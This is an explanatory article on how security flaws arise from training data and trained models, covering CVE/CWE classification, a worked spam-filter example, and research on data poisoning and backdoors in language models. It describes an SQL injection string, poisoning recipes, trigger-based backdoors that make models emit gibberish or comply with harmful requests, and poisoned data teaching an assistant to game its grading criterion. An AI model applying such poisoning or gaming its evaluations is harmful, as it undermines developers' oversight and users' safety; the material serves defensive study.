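# Security weaknesses in training data and trained models, and how they are classified

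## What counts as a weakness, and how a trained model gets its behaviour

In machine learning, a training procedure uses examples to set the numbers that determine what a program does. Spam filters and chatbots are built this way. Their security depends on these examples and numbers as well as on their code. If someone slips false examples into the training data, or if the examples were wrong from the start, the finished system can behave dangerously even though its code contains no mistakes.

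Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that assigns identifying numbers to disclosed security flaws in particular software and hardware products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes the types of condition that cause such flaws. Both were developed around ordinary software, and specialists disagree about how far they can or should cover flaws that come from training data or trained models.

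### Attack, vulnerability and weakness

Many web applications keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands in the language SQL. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the list's entry for a common mistake with such commands, gives the example of a program that shows users the items they own. The program builds its SQL command by joining some fixed text, the name of the logged-in user and whatever that user typed into a search box. The typed text sits between two quotation marks, which mark where it begins and ends for the database.

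A user with the name wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after `name` closes the text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition for returning an item is now `owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so an item qualifies if wiley owns it and it has the right name, or if `'a'='a'`. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every user's items.

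The text wiley typed is the attack. The vulnerability is the exploitable condition in this one program, whose search box lets a user rewrite the command. The weakness is the general type of condition, in which a program builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. Any number of programs can have this weakness. MITRE gives a case from 2008 in which attackers compromised a large number of web servers using the same string against many different programs. That one attack exploited many vulnerabilities, all of which were instances of the same weakness.

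The remedies differ too. The program's owner can patch that one search box, but removing the weakness requires a change of method, such as using parameterised queries. With these, the program sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever characters it contains.

A CVE identifier refers to a single vulnerability, while a CWE entry describes a type of weakness. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the identifier lets several parties be confident that they are discussing the same flaw. CWE-89 is one of the 956 weaknesses in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, and any number of CVE records can be examples of it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adds a more specific level, the instance, which is a particular computer or service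 that uses a vulnerable product, such as one an organisation finds when it scans its own machines.

People easily confuse these levels. "SQL injection", for example, is the everyday name of a weakness, but it describes what an attacker does. MITRE's entry lists it as an attack-oriented phrase, and the official name starts with "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements". The confusion is older than CWE. MITRE's *Twenty Years of CWE* recounts that some early descriptions of flaws gave the method of attack or the resulting damage but left out the condition that made the attack possible. Researchers built a forerunner of CWE by sorting more than 1,500 real CVE records into roughly 290 recurring types. In machine learning, too, many of the best-known terms are names of attacks. "Data poisoning", for instance, means adding or changing training data to change what the trained model does, but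 the term doesn't specify what condition in the product made that possible.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances, so a weakness need not be exploitable. For example, a program might build SQL commands by joining pieces of text unsafely but use only text written by its own programmers, so no outsider could exploit it. Spring and colleagues found CWE ambiguous on whether such harmless cases count as weaknesses.

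Definitions of a vulnerability vary, and the differences matter for trained models. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* takes an older definition from MITRE's rules for CVE. That definition requires a weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" and adds that repair typically involves changes to code. NIST (2022), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, also says that repair typically involves code changes. This definition does not fit trained models well. A model's learned numbers take part in the computation, so they might count as computational logic, but nobody wrote them as code, and editing the code does not repair them.

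The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a wider definition. Its *Vulnerability* applies the term to any set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition does not mention code, and CERT/CC lists software defects as one possible cause alongside configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. Spring and colleagues adopted this definition for machine learning. The CVE Program's own definition now includes CERT/CC's wording, together with a clause about exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

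MITRE describes a security policy as the set of behaviours, properties and resources that are valid for a product in operation, and considers it generally implicit in the code or the programmer's assumptions. In the SQL example, the command shows the policy, which is to return only items whose owner is the logged-in user. A learned email filter's policy might be to keep malicious messages out of the inbox, but its code doesn't specify which messages are malicious. That information is in the labels on the training examples.

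### How training works

Suppose a company builds such a filter. The example is invented, and much simpler than a real product. A fixed piece of code reads each message and turns it into one number, its score, which is higher the more suspicious features the message has. The programmers do not know at what score a message becomes too suspicious to deliver, so they leave that to training. They collect 200 old messages, of which people have labelled 100 benign and 100 malicious. The benign messages have a mean score of 2 and the malicious ones a mean score of 8. The program puts its threshold at the midpoint,

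$$\frac{2 + 8}{2} = 5,$$

and from then on it blocks every message that scores above 5 and delivers the rest.

This is training in miniature. The numbers that training sets, and that determine how a model turns an input into an output, are the model's parameters, or weights. The filter has two of them, the benign mean and the malicious mean, and the threshold follows from these. A large language model has billions. To choose parameters one needs a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model with given parameters fits one example. Training then looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all the examples:

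$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th example, $y_i$ is its label, $n$ is the number of examples, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\ell$ is the loss. "Arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest.

In the filter, the loss on a message is the squared distance between its score $s_i$ and the parameter for its label. With $b$ as the parameter for benign messages and $m$ as the one for malicious messages, training minimises

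$$\frac{1}{200}\left[\sum_{\text{benign}} (s_i - b)^2 + \sum_{\text{malicious}} (s_i - m)^2\right].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so the differences $s_i - b$ over the benign messages add up to zero. This makes $b$ the mean of the 100 benign scores, which is 2. The same calculation gives $m = 8$. A new message gets the label of the nearer mean, so the border between the two labels is 5. The parameters of a large model can't be solved for directly in this way. Instead, training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, measures the loss on some of the examples, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

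The company wants few errors on future messages. Nobody can calculate the loss on those in advance, so training aims for a low average loss on old messages instead, treating them as a sample of the future ones. This is reasonable as long as both come from the same source, because the average over a large random sample is usually close to the average over the whole population. In security this is the first assumption to fail, because people who send malicious mail change their messages to get past filters, and some of them may have influenced the sample. The formula gives each of the 200 messages the same weight, regardless of who supplied or labelled it.

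### Correct code, unsafe behaviour

The filter's specification is to average the scores under each label, put the threshold halfway between the averages, and block any message that scores higher. A reviewer can compare the code with it line by line and find nothing wrong. If the malicious messages in the training file had averaged 12 instead of 8, the same code would put the threshold at 7, and a malicious message with a score of 6, which the original filter blocks, would reach the inbox. If senders can use the higher threshold to get malicious mail delivered, this second filter has a vulnerability in CERT/CC's sense, even though its code has no faulty line to patch.

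The company would have had little need to train the filter if someone could define malicious messages precisely enough to test code against the definition. So although the specification was at fault for not requiring the filter to keep malicious mail out, pointing this out doesn't help much.

Faultless code has also been insecure before. MD5 is a published procedure for computing a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found practical ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so every program that carries out MD5 correctly has the same weakness. Spring and colleagues cite the CVE identifier for this flaw, CVE-2004-2761, as a precedent for numbering a vulnerability in an algorithm. The comparison is limited because MD5's fault lies in the written procedure, where any cryptographer can study it. The filter's procedure may be sensible, and its fault is in a stored number,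 which is 7 when it should be 5.

Proving a flaw also takes more evidence in a trained model. One successful attempt by wiley proves that the program with the search box is vulnerable, but one malicious message in the inbox proves little about the filter. Scores scatter around their means, so even a filter trained on good data will occasionally let through a malicious message that scores 4 and block a harmless newsletter that scores 6. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who discuss how vulnerability reporting might carry over to machine learning, count among the main differences from traditional software that an issue in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. A convincing report about the filter would have to demonstrate, for example, that rewording malicious messages in a certain way gets them through much more often than the normal error rate would predict.

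### Where a weakness can enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by NIST, says machine-learning systems have extra exposure to attack because they are statistical and based on data. The email filter could have weaknesses in four places.

An attack can begin in the training data, where planted messages or wrong labels change the two means and so move the threshold. After training, the company stores the parameters in a file, and anyone who supplies that file or can write to it can change the threshold from 5 to 9. The code then loads the 9 and runs exactly as specified. An attacker without access to the data or the file still controls the input, and can reword a malicious message until it scores 4. Someone can also use the filter's output to narrow down where the threshold lies, by sending test messages and watching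 which ones it blocks. The outputs of larger models can reveal parts of their training data.

A condition can be a weakness even if no attacker created it. A developer, not Wiley, wrote the faulty search program, and the fault was a mistake. MITRE's *New to CWE* describes developers as the source of weaknesses in many cases. An employee who carelessly labels malicious messages as benign can leave the filter as easy to get past as a saboteur would. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without any adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, which makes sense in a classification of attacks. A list of weaknesses instead covers any condition that someone could exploit, however it arose.

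AI systems also contain many ordinary bugs. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, had a buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Spring and colleagues use this flaw, identified as CVE-2018-10055, as their example of one that existing practice handles without difficulty. A developer can find the faulty line, correct it and release a new version, regardless of what data any model was trained on.

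## Training data altered by an attacker

Suppose the company retrains its email filter every month. Blocked messages go to a junk folder, and when a user marks one of them "not junk", the program adds it to the training file with the label benign. Someone who sends malicious mail opens 20 accounts, sends each of them a message so full of suspicious features that it scores 10, and marks all 20 messages "not junk". At the next retraining the benign mean rises from 2 to

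$$b = \frac{100 \cdot 2 + 20 \cdot 10}{120} \approx 3.33,$$

which moves the threshold from 5 to about 5.67. A malicious message with a score of 5.5 now gets through to every customer.

The attacker has poisoned the data without touching the code or the stored parameters. This was possible because people whom the company has no reason to trust can add labelled examples to the training file, and nothing limits how far those examples can move the parameters. These two conditions together are the weakness, and they existed before anyone exploited them. The weakness resembles the search box fault in the SQL example, but here a stranger's input becomes part of the rule for blocking mail rather than part of a command.

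Real products have had the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. In another case, people submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the malware service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than a day after releasing it in 2016. The attackers relied on the fact that all of these systems kept learning from new material after their release.

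### The attacker's problem

An attacker who poisons data can't set the threshold directly. They choose examples, training turns the examples into parameters, and only then does it become clear whether the attack worked. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation of the previous section, with $D$ for the genuine examples and $P$ for the planted ones, the attacker looks for

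$$\max_{P \in \Delta} \; A\big(\hat{\theta}(P)\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training on the combined data. $A$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker's aim, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. If the attacker only wants to make the model perform worse, $A$ can be the model's average loss on clean test examples, which the attacker tries to maximise.

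For the filter this is easy to solve. If the attacker plants $k$ messages that each score $s$, the threshold becomes

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200 + ks}{100 + k} + 8\right).$$

Twenty messages that each score 10 give 5.67, and so do eight that each score 20. A single message would be enough if it could score 137. Whether it can depends on $\Delta$, which here means how the scoring code handles absurd messages. If the code capped scores at 10, the attacker would again need 20 accounts.

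For most models, no formula gives the effect of changing the planted data, so the model has to be retrained after each change to see the effect. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this retraining for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by a border with the widest possible margin. The best border shifts smoothly when one training example moves, so they could calculate which small change to a planted example would raise the error most, make that change, update the border and repeat.

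Biggio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. To attack a classifier that tells 7s from 1s, they took an image of a 7, labelled it as a 1 and let the procedure alter its pixels, which gradually straightened the bottom of the 7. In the runs they present, adding this one image to the training data raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. That is a large increase for one image, but the training set had only 100. They also assumed that the attacker knew all of the training data, which they called generally unrealistic. They suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data and use it to work out the attack.

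The first known poisoning attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Many later attacks avoid heavy computation by planting examples that follow a simple recipe.

### What attackers try to achieve

In indiscriminate poisoning, also called availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do its job badly in general. An early attack on spam filters used spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. In the invented filter, such padding would lower a message's score. Suppose 20 padded messages score 2 each and their recipients correctly report them as malicious. The mean score of malicious messages falls from 8 to 7 and the threshold from 5 to 4.5, so the filter starts to block harmless mail that scores 4.7. If the attacker does this on a larger scale, users will switch the filter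 off. The developer can usually notice the attack, because the model's accuracy drops on any decent test.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer only on inputs the attacker picked in advance. The email filter is too simple for this because it has a single threshold, and raising it to admit the attacker's message also admits every other malicious message in the same range. A model with millions of parameters can change its answer on one image and hardly change on the rest, so testing its overall accuracy reveals very little.

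A backdoor makes a model misbehave on any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need to know the inputs beforehand. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* with a system for recognising US traffic signs. They made copies of training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the signs, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model trained on this data averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a model trained on unaltered data, but it misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

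Testing on ordinary images couldn't have exposed this, because none of those images had the trigger. But Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, a contractor who handled all of the victim's training. In their experiments with handwritten digits, where they could more easily vary the share of altered images, the attack still worked when that share was 10% of the training set, which is a lot for an outsider to plant.

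Attacks with false labels require some control over labelling, which attackers often lack because experts or other software assign the labels. In a clean-label attack, the planted examples have labels that look right to a careful reviewer. One method, feature collision, works on image classifiers that first turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its features and then classify the list. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake a particular photograph of a dog for a cat. They alter a picture of a cat, too slightly for anyone to notice, until its list nearly matches that of the dog photograph. A reviewer sees a cat and labels it "cat". Training then teaches the model to associate similar lists with "cat", and the dog photograph's list is one of them. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they typically need more planted examples than backdoors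 with false labels.

People also use the word "poisoning" for attacks on documents that a trained model looks up while it answers. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026), for example, describes an attacker who plants insecure code in a library from which a programming assistant retrieves examples, and the assistant copies the flaw into new programs. The attack requires no change to the training data or the model's parameters. Deleting the planted document ends the attack, whereas a model that has learned from a poisoned training example keeps what it learned after the example is deleted.

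### How much poison a large model needs

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get text into that collection. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning such datasets is practical. According to the summary of that work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset often used for pretraining.

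Whether 0.27% is a lot depends on how much poison an attack needs. Earlier experiments measured this as a percentage of the training data. One from 2024, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models are safer than small ones, because their training sets are larger and the attacker has to write more. This is true of the email filter. If the company had trained it on 20,000 messages instead of 200, with the same averages, the attacker's 20 messages would have moved the threshold from 5 to only 5.008.

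Souly and colleagues tested whether language models behave the same way. Their study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it meets a trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets. To make a poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, added the trigger, and then added 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)

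They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. Into each training set they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. The 250 documents together contain about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training data shrinks as the models grow:

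| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers tested the backdoor by giving each model 300 pieces of clean text to continue, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for random tokens. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes, while the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was not visibly better protected.

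The result held in other set-ups. Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The same was true of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

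The trigger is probably part of the reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison the way it does in the email filter. The filter combines all benign messages into one average, so every genuine message moves that average away from the planted ones. Ordinary documents almost never contain SUDO in angle brackets, so they provide no evidence that anything other than gibberish follows it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

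On these figures, the 0.27% of Dolma that an attacker might reach through Wikipedia is more than 1,500 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model. But the main experiment tested a very simple behaviour, which Anthropic describes as low-stakes. Anthropic also notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faults into code or bypass a model's safety training. Nobody knows yet whether these harder backdoors also need only a fixed number of documents, or whether the pattern continues in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

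The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, so Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Previous research on whether backdoors survive the later rounds is inconclusive. Anthropic adds that attackers have always found it harder to get a page into a training set than to write enough text, since someone who can guarantee that one page is included can make it longer.

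### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the study of 250 documents, clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor appears only after someone adds clean data.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a public language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They instructed one copy to answer everything in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers, beginning each request with the name Michael. This gave them 5,000 lists with no German words. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from data generated by a copy of itself, even if the data shows no sign of the trait. Here, a fresh copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists showed no visible change and never answered in German.

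Clarke and colleagues then mixed in 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

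They explain this with a small statistical model. Every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and training has to link the German trait to one or the other. Training tends to make small changes to the model, and linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to a single name, because the task makes up most of each example. The trait then never shows in answers to ordinary questions, which don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so adding them to the training set leaves the name as the only feature that can account for the trait.

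In the formula they derive, the trained model shows a fraction $L$ of the trait when the trigger is present:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. Clarke and colleagues set $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at about 0.03 no matter how many are added.

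The experiments mostly fit this explanation. The German disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names. At least about 500 poisoned lists were needed, even with 100,000 clean ones. But the formula can't explain why a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

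The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. In a test closer to AI safety, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion for judging its work, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Mixing in normal answers raised the rate of broadly harmful or hostile responses under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

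These experiments fine-tuned two small language models and one tiny classifier on poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. In the German experiment with Gemma, switching to a simpler training algorithm eliminated the effect. It is too early to expect the same in the pretraining of a large model. The findings are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, whose clean documents were ordinary text without the trigger. Those documents may have provided all the contrast the backdoor needed from the start, in which case adding more would make little difference.

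A company that buys a dataset may train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then mix the dataset with its own data. Clarke and colleagues' results mean that a model trained on the mixture can still have a backdoor, because whether a set of examples is harmless depends partly on the other data used in training.

### Defences

Poisoning requires both an untrusted source and examples with unlimited influence, so a defence can target either. Developers can control where data comes from, remove suspicious examples, or train in a way that limits how much a few examples can affect the model.

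Controlling the source means recording where each example came from and who could alter it, a practice called provenance. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it along with access controls and checks that a dataset has not changed since it was approved. The email company could ignore "not junk" clicks and have its own staff label a sample of mail. This would stop the attacker with 20 accounts, but the company would lose its users' reports, which are the quickest way to learn about new kinds of malicious mail. Provenance also assumes that the approved sources are honest, because a digital signature can prove that a file is the one a supplier sent but not that nobody at the supplier tampered with it. The approach is barely usable for pretraining on the web, because no developer can vouch for everyone who wrote those pages.

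Filtering, or data sanitisation, relies instead on poisoned examples looking different from genuine ones. A message labelled benign that scores 10 is odd when most benign messages score around 2, so a program could discard it as an outlier. The attacker can respond by planting 80 messages that score 5, which look much more ordinary but produce the same threshold of 5.67. The outlier check still helps, because the attacker now needs four times as many messages.

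Another method, Reject On Negative Impact, adds examples one at a time and excludes any that lower the model's accuracy. One planted message with a score of 10 moves the filter's threshold from 5 to 5.04, and a test on a few hundred messages would probably not detect the difference. The attack depends on the combined effect of 20 messages, so checking each one separately can miss it.

Filters also have trouble with backdoors. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better when the poison is a large share of the data, and some well-known ones failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. More fundamentally, one analysis they cite found that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, a model that links yellow squares to speed limits has learned a real regularity in its training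 set. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

Robust training leaves the examples in place and changes the training procedure. One version, the trimmed loss, ignores the examples that fit worst. If the filter dropped the 20 benign-labelled messages furthest from the rest, it would probably drop all 20 of the attacker's, and the threshold would return to about 5. This depends on guessing how many messages the attacker planted. An attacker who plants 40 loses 20 of them, and the other 20 still move the threshold to 5.67. If nobody has planted anything, the company discards 20 genuine messages, many of them perhaps unusual newsletters, and the filter becomes more likely to block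 newsletters. Developers can also use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can change the result much. Its protection weakens as the number of planted examples grows, and it tends to make models less accurate.

All of these methods can fail against an attacker who knows about them. Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no attack below a certain size can change a given decision. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each group, and decides by a vote among the models. Suppose the company trains 51 small filters this way, and 40 of them vote to block a message while 11 vote to deliver it. If the program assigns messages to groups by a fixed rule that depends only on their content, each planted message goes into one group and can affect only one vote. To reverse the decision,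 the attacker has to change 15 votes, which would make it 25 against 26, so 14 planted messages can't reverse it, whatever they contain.

The guarantee is real but small, and it requires many models, each trained on little data. With 200 messages in 51 groups, each filter would learn from about four and make many mistakes even without an attacker. The demands are far greater for language models. To guarantee a decision against 250 planted documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agreed, and each would see about a five-hundredth of the data. Most defences against backdoors come from research on image classifiers with fixed triggers. A vote is also harder to define when the output is a page of text instead of one of two labels.

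If an attack gets through anyway, the company has to repair the model. This is simple for the email filter once someone notices the 20 messages. The company deletes them and retrains the filter, and the threshold returns to 5. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. For a large language model, that could mean finding 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens and then paying to pretrain the model again. A developer is therefore more likely to try to remove the backdoor through further training, and then has to show that it is gone.

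## Training data that is wrong without an attacker

The email company's training file can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose an employee sorting the 200 messages takes 10 of the 100 malicious ones for harmless and labels them benign. If the 10 are a random selection, they score about 8 on average, and the benign mean becomes

$$b = \frac{100 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 8}{110} \approx 2.55.$$

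The other 90 malicious messages still average 8, so the threshold moves from 5 to only 5.27, and the filter gets slightly worse.

Now suppose the 10 mistakes all concern one malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code, and that this family arrives in convincing invoices. If these messages score like the rest, the threshold is again 5.27, because this filter uses only each message's score. A more flexible model can learn a separate rule for each kind of message, so it matters which messages are mislabelled. Say the malicious messages come from ten families, with 10 messages each. Random errors affect about one message per family, and the nine correct labels outweigh it. If all 10 errors fall on the invoice family, every message from that family is labelled benign, and the model learns to deliver them. Anyone who later sends that malware can get it past the filter without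 having tampered with the training data.

In both cases, 5% of the labels in the file are wrong, so the error rate alone is little help in judging security. Dataset audits usually report this rate.

### Measured error rates

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit, covering the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose label disagreed with a model's confident prediction, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. In ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, about 6% were wrong.

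Later audits with more human checking have found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's whole validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. They also revised the class definitions, which may account for some of the increase. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of the main benchmark for sorting scanned documents and found about 10.5% mislabelled. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn questions into SQL. Errors in 47 of those tasks remained after the benchmark's maintainers had done their own review.

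Most of these errors are in test data, where they hide what a model has learned without changing it. If the company's test file also labels the invoice family benign, the filter is scored as correct for delivering it. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors they confirmed were mostly systematic, such as one animal repeatedly taken for a similar one. On the mislabelled images, larger models agreed with the original labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often.

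Concentrated errors are also harder to find automatically. A program like the one in the 2021 audit flags examples whose labels disagree with a model's predictions. If every invoice message has the same wrong label, a model trained on those labels will predict that label too, so the program won't flag them.

### Labels in security data

Few companies can pay experts to analyse every malicious file, so malware detectors commonly learn from labels produced by antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an attacker can also use this reliance to poison training data deliberately. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked such labels on 8,172 malicious Android apps whose families human analysts had named in published reports. Where the antivirus company Kaspersky's product gave a family name, it conflicted with the analysts' name in 55% of cases. Two tools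 that combine the results of many antivirus products did better, but still conflicted in 43% and 37% of cases. For a quarter of the apps that both tools had named, they agreed on a name that conflicted with the analysts'.

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the distribution of label errors affects accuracy. A classifier trained on the analysts' labels named the right family for 96.8% of test apps. When they replaced as many labels as Kaspersky had got wrong with wrong families chosen at random, accuracy fell to 81.4%. When they replaced the same share but followed Kaspersky's typical confusions, it fell to 54.2%. With about half the labels wrong at random, the right name is still the most common one for most families, because the wrong labels are spread over more than a hundred alternatives. A consistent confusion can give a family more wrong labels than right ones, as with the invoices.

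These errors concern which family a malicious app belongs to, and an app filed under the wrong family may still be blocked. Labels that only separate malicious from benign seem more stable. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compared the old antivirus labels on its two training sets with recent ones and found that they agreed on 98% and 97% of samples. This suggests little random noise, but it is weaker evidence against consistent mistakes, since an antivirus product that misjudges a family may keep misjudging it for years.

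Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, learn from recordings of staged attacks. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers usually label this traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. A harmless connection between the same two machines during that time would also count as an attack. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used of these datasets, had systematic labelling errors that other researchers later corrected. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites work showing that such errors substantially change how well detectors appear to perform.

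Correctly labeled data can also produce an inaccurate model if it differs from the data the model is later used on. The earlier filter's threshold of 7, for example, could have come from correctly labeled data if the company had collected its malicious messages in a month when attackers sent only crude ones. The filter would still let subtler ones through. The cleaned version of CIC-IDS2017 has 1.4 million benign connections but only 104 attacks on web applications and 11 that use Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. A detector could miss every Heartbleed attack and its overall accuracy would barely change.

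### Shortcuts

A model can also learn a pattern that exists in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Relying on such a spurious correlation works during training but fails elsewhere. The documents in RVL-CDIP come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of them carry an identification code stamped for the litigation. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of these codes alone. It classified 69% of documents correctly into 16 equally large categories, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When they removed the codes, a leading model that used the whole page lost 11 percentage points of accuracy.

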